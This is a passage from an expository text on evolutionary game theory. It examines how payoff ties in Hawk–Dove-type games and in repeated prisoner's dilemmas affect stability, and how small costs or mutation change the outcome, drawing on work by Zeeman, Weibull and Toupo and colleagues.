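The payoffs above contain a second tie that can explain the new attractor. In a population of 60% Hawks and 40% Bullies, everyone earns 1.2. A rare Retaliator also earns 1.2, because it fights both opponents as a Hawk does, so its eigenvalue is zero. Retaliators invade in the original game only because a Retaliator earns 4 more against another Retaliator than a Hawk does, and they take about 13 time units to grow from 1% to 2%.

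Suppose that Retaliators, being slower to escalate, earn 0.1 less than Hawks against Hawks and Bullies, and that Mice earn 0.1 less than before against Retaliators. Both zero eigenvalues become −0.1. The all-Retaliator population and the mixture of Hawks and Bullies are then both asymptotically stable, and an unstable equilibrium with about 2.4% Retaliators lies between them. With changes of the opposite sign, Mice would invade the Retaliators, and Retaliators would invade the mixture much faster. The original game does not determine which outcome to expect, and this supports Zeeman's objection.

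Some versions of the game don't depend on the tie. If the prize is worth only 4 and long contests waste 6, Retaliators earn −1 against one another and Bullies can invade them. The population then settles at one third Bullies and two thirds Retaliators. Both absent strategies earn strictly less at this equilibrium, and Schuster and colleagues note that fluctuations cause no problem there.

### Ties that come from the rules

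The reply to Zeeman is that the payoff matrices of some games cannot be arbitrary. The nine payoffs in this repeated prisoner's dilemma depend only on the benefit b, the cost c and the number of rounds m. Changing these moves the point where the line stops attracting, x = mc/(b(m − 1)), but always cooperate and tit-for-tat still tie. Going from 10 to 20 rounds, for example, moves the point from 37% to 35%. A result about almost all payoff matrices therefore need not hold for almost all repeated games.

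Games with successive decisions produce exact ties for a similar reason. In an example of Weibull's, two players first choose whether to enter a prisoner's dilemma, and both receive 2 if either stays out. A complete strategy also specifies whether to cooperate after entering, even for a player who never enters. The two strategies that stay out differ only in this unused plan, so they earn the same payoff against every opponent. Changing the payoff for staying out changes both strategies' payoffs equally, so the tie remains.

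If everyone stays out in Weibull's game, every alternative earns 2 and all eigenvalues are zero. But players who enter and cooperate earn 4 against one another, while those who stay out still earn 2. If nobody else enters, the entrants' share y grows at the rate 2y²(1 − y). They can therefore invade, so staying out is not even neutrally stable.

The reply is less convincing if a realistic change to the game breaks the tie. Toupo and colleagues mention two such changes. Using tit-for-tat may reduce a player's payoff, because the player has to observe and remember the partner's last move. Mistakes also affect tit-for-tat more, because one accidental defection can start a series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players, while unconditional cooperators ignore it.

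Suppose playing tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by k per ten-round game. Only the two corners on the line then remain equilibria, and unconditional cooperators slowly replace tit-for-tat. This agrees with Neil Fenichel's 1972 theorem that a normally hyperbolic curve survives a small change in the equations as an invariant curve, though the motion on it may change.

A new interior equilibrium also appears, with 10/27 tit-for-tat and k/9 defectors. Its two eigenvalues have a positive sum, 20k/27, so for small k the arches around x = 10/27 become turns of an outward spiral. With k = 0.09, less than half a percent of what two cooperators earn, the equilibrium contains 1% defectors, and small deviations from it grow by about a third in each turn of 8.4 time units. Almost every population eventually consists only of defectors. Toupo and colleagues find the same outcome in their infinitely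 repeated version for every positive cost.

Mutation can preserve cooperation despite the cost. Toupo and colleagues allow mutation from just one strategy to one other and find stable cycles for each of the six possible directions when the cost and mutation rate lie in a suitable range. In these cycles, the shares of defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators rise in turn. When tit-for-tat mutates into always cooperate, the population can also settle at a stable mixture of all three strategies, in another range of cost and mutation rate. In both ranges, populations that start with enough defectors still end with defectors only.

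The line can still describe the population well for some time. With k = 0.01, unconditional cooperators take about 270 time units to reduce tit-for-tat from 90% to 10/27. Over the first few units, rare defectors decline at a rate of about 14, almost exactly as they would without the cost. We could therefore treat the cooperative mixture as stable over ten time units, but not over a thousand.
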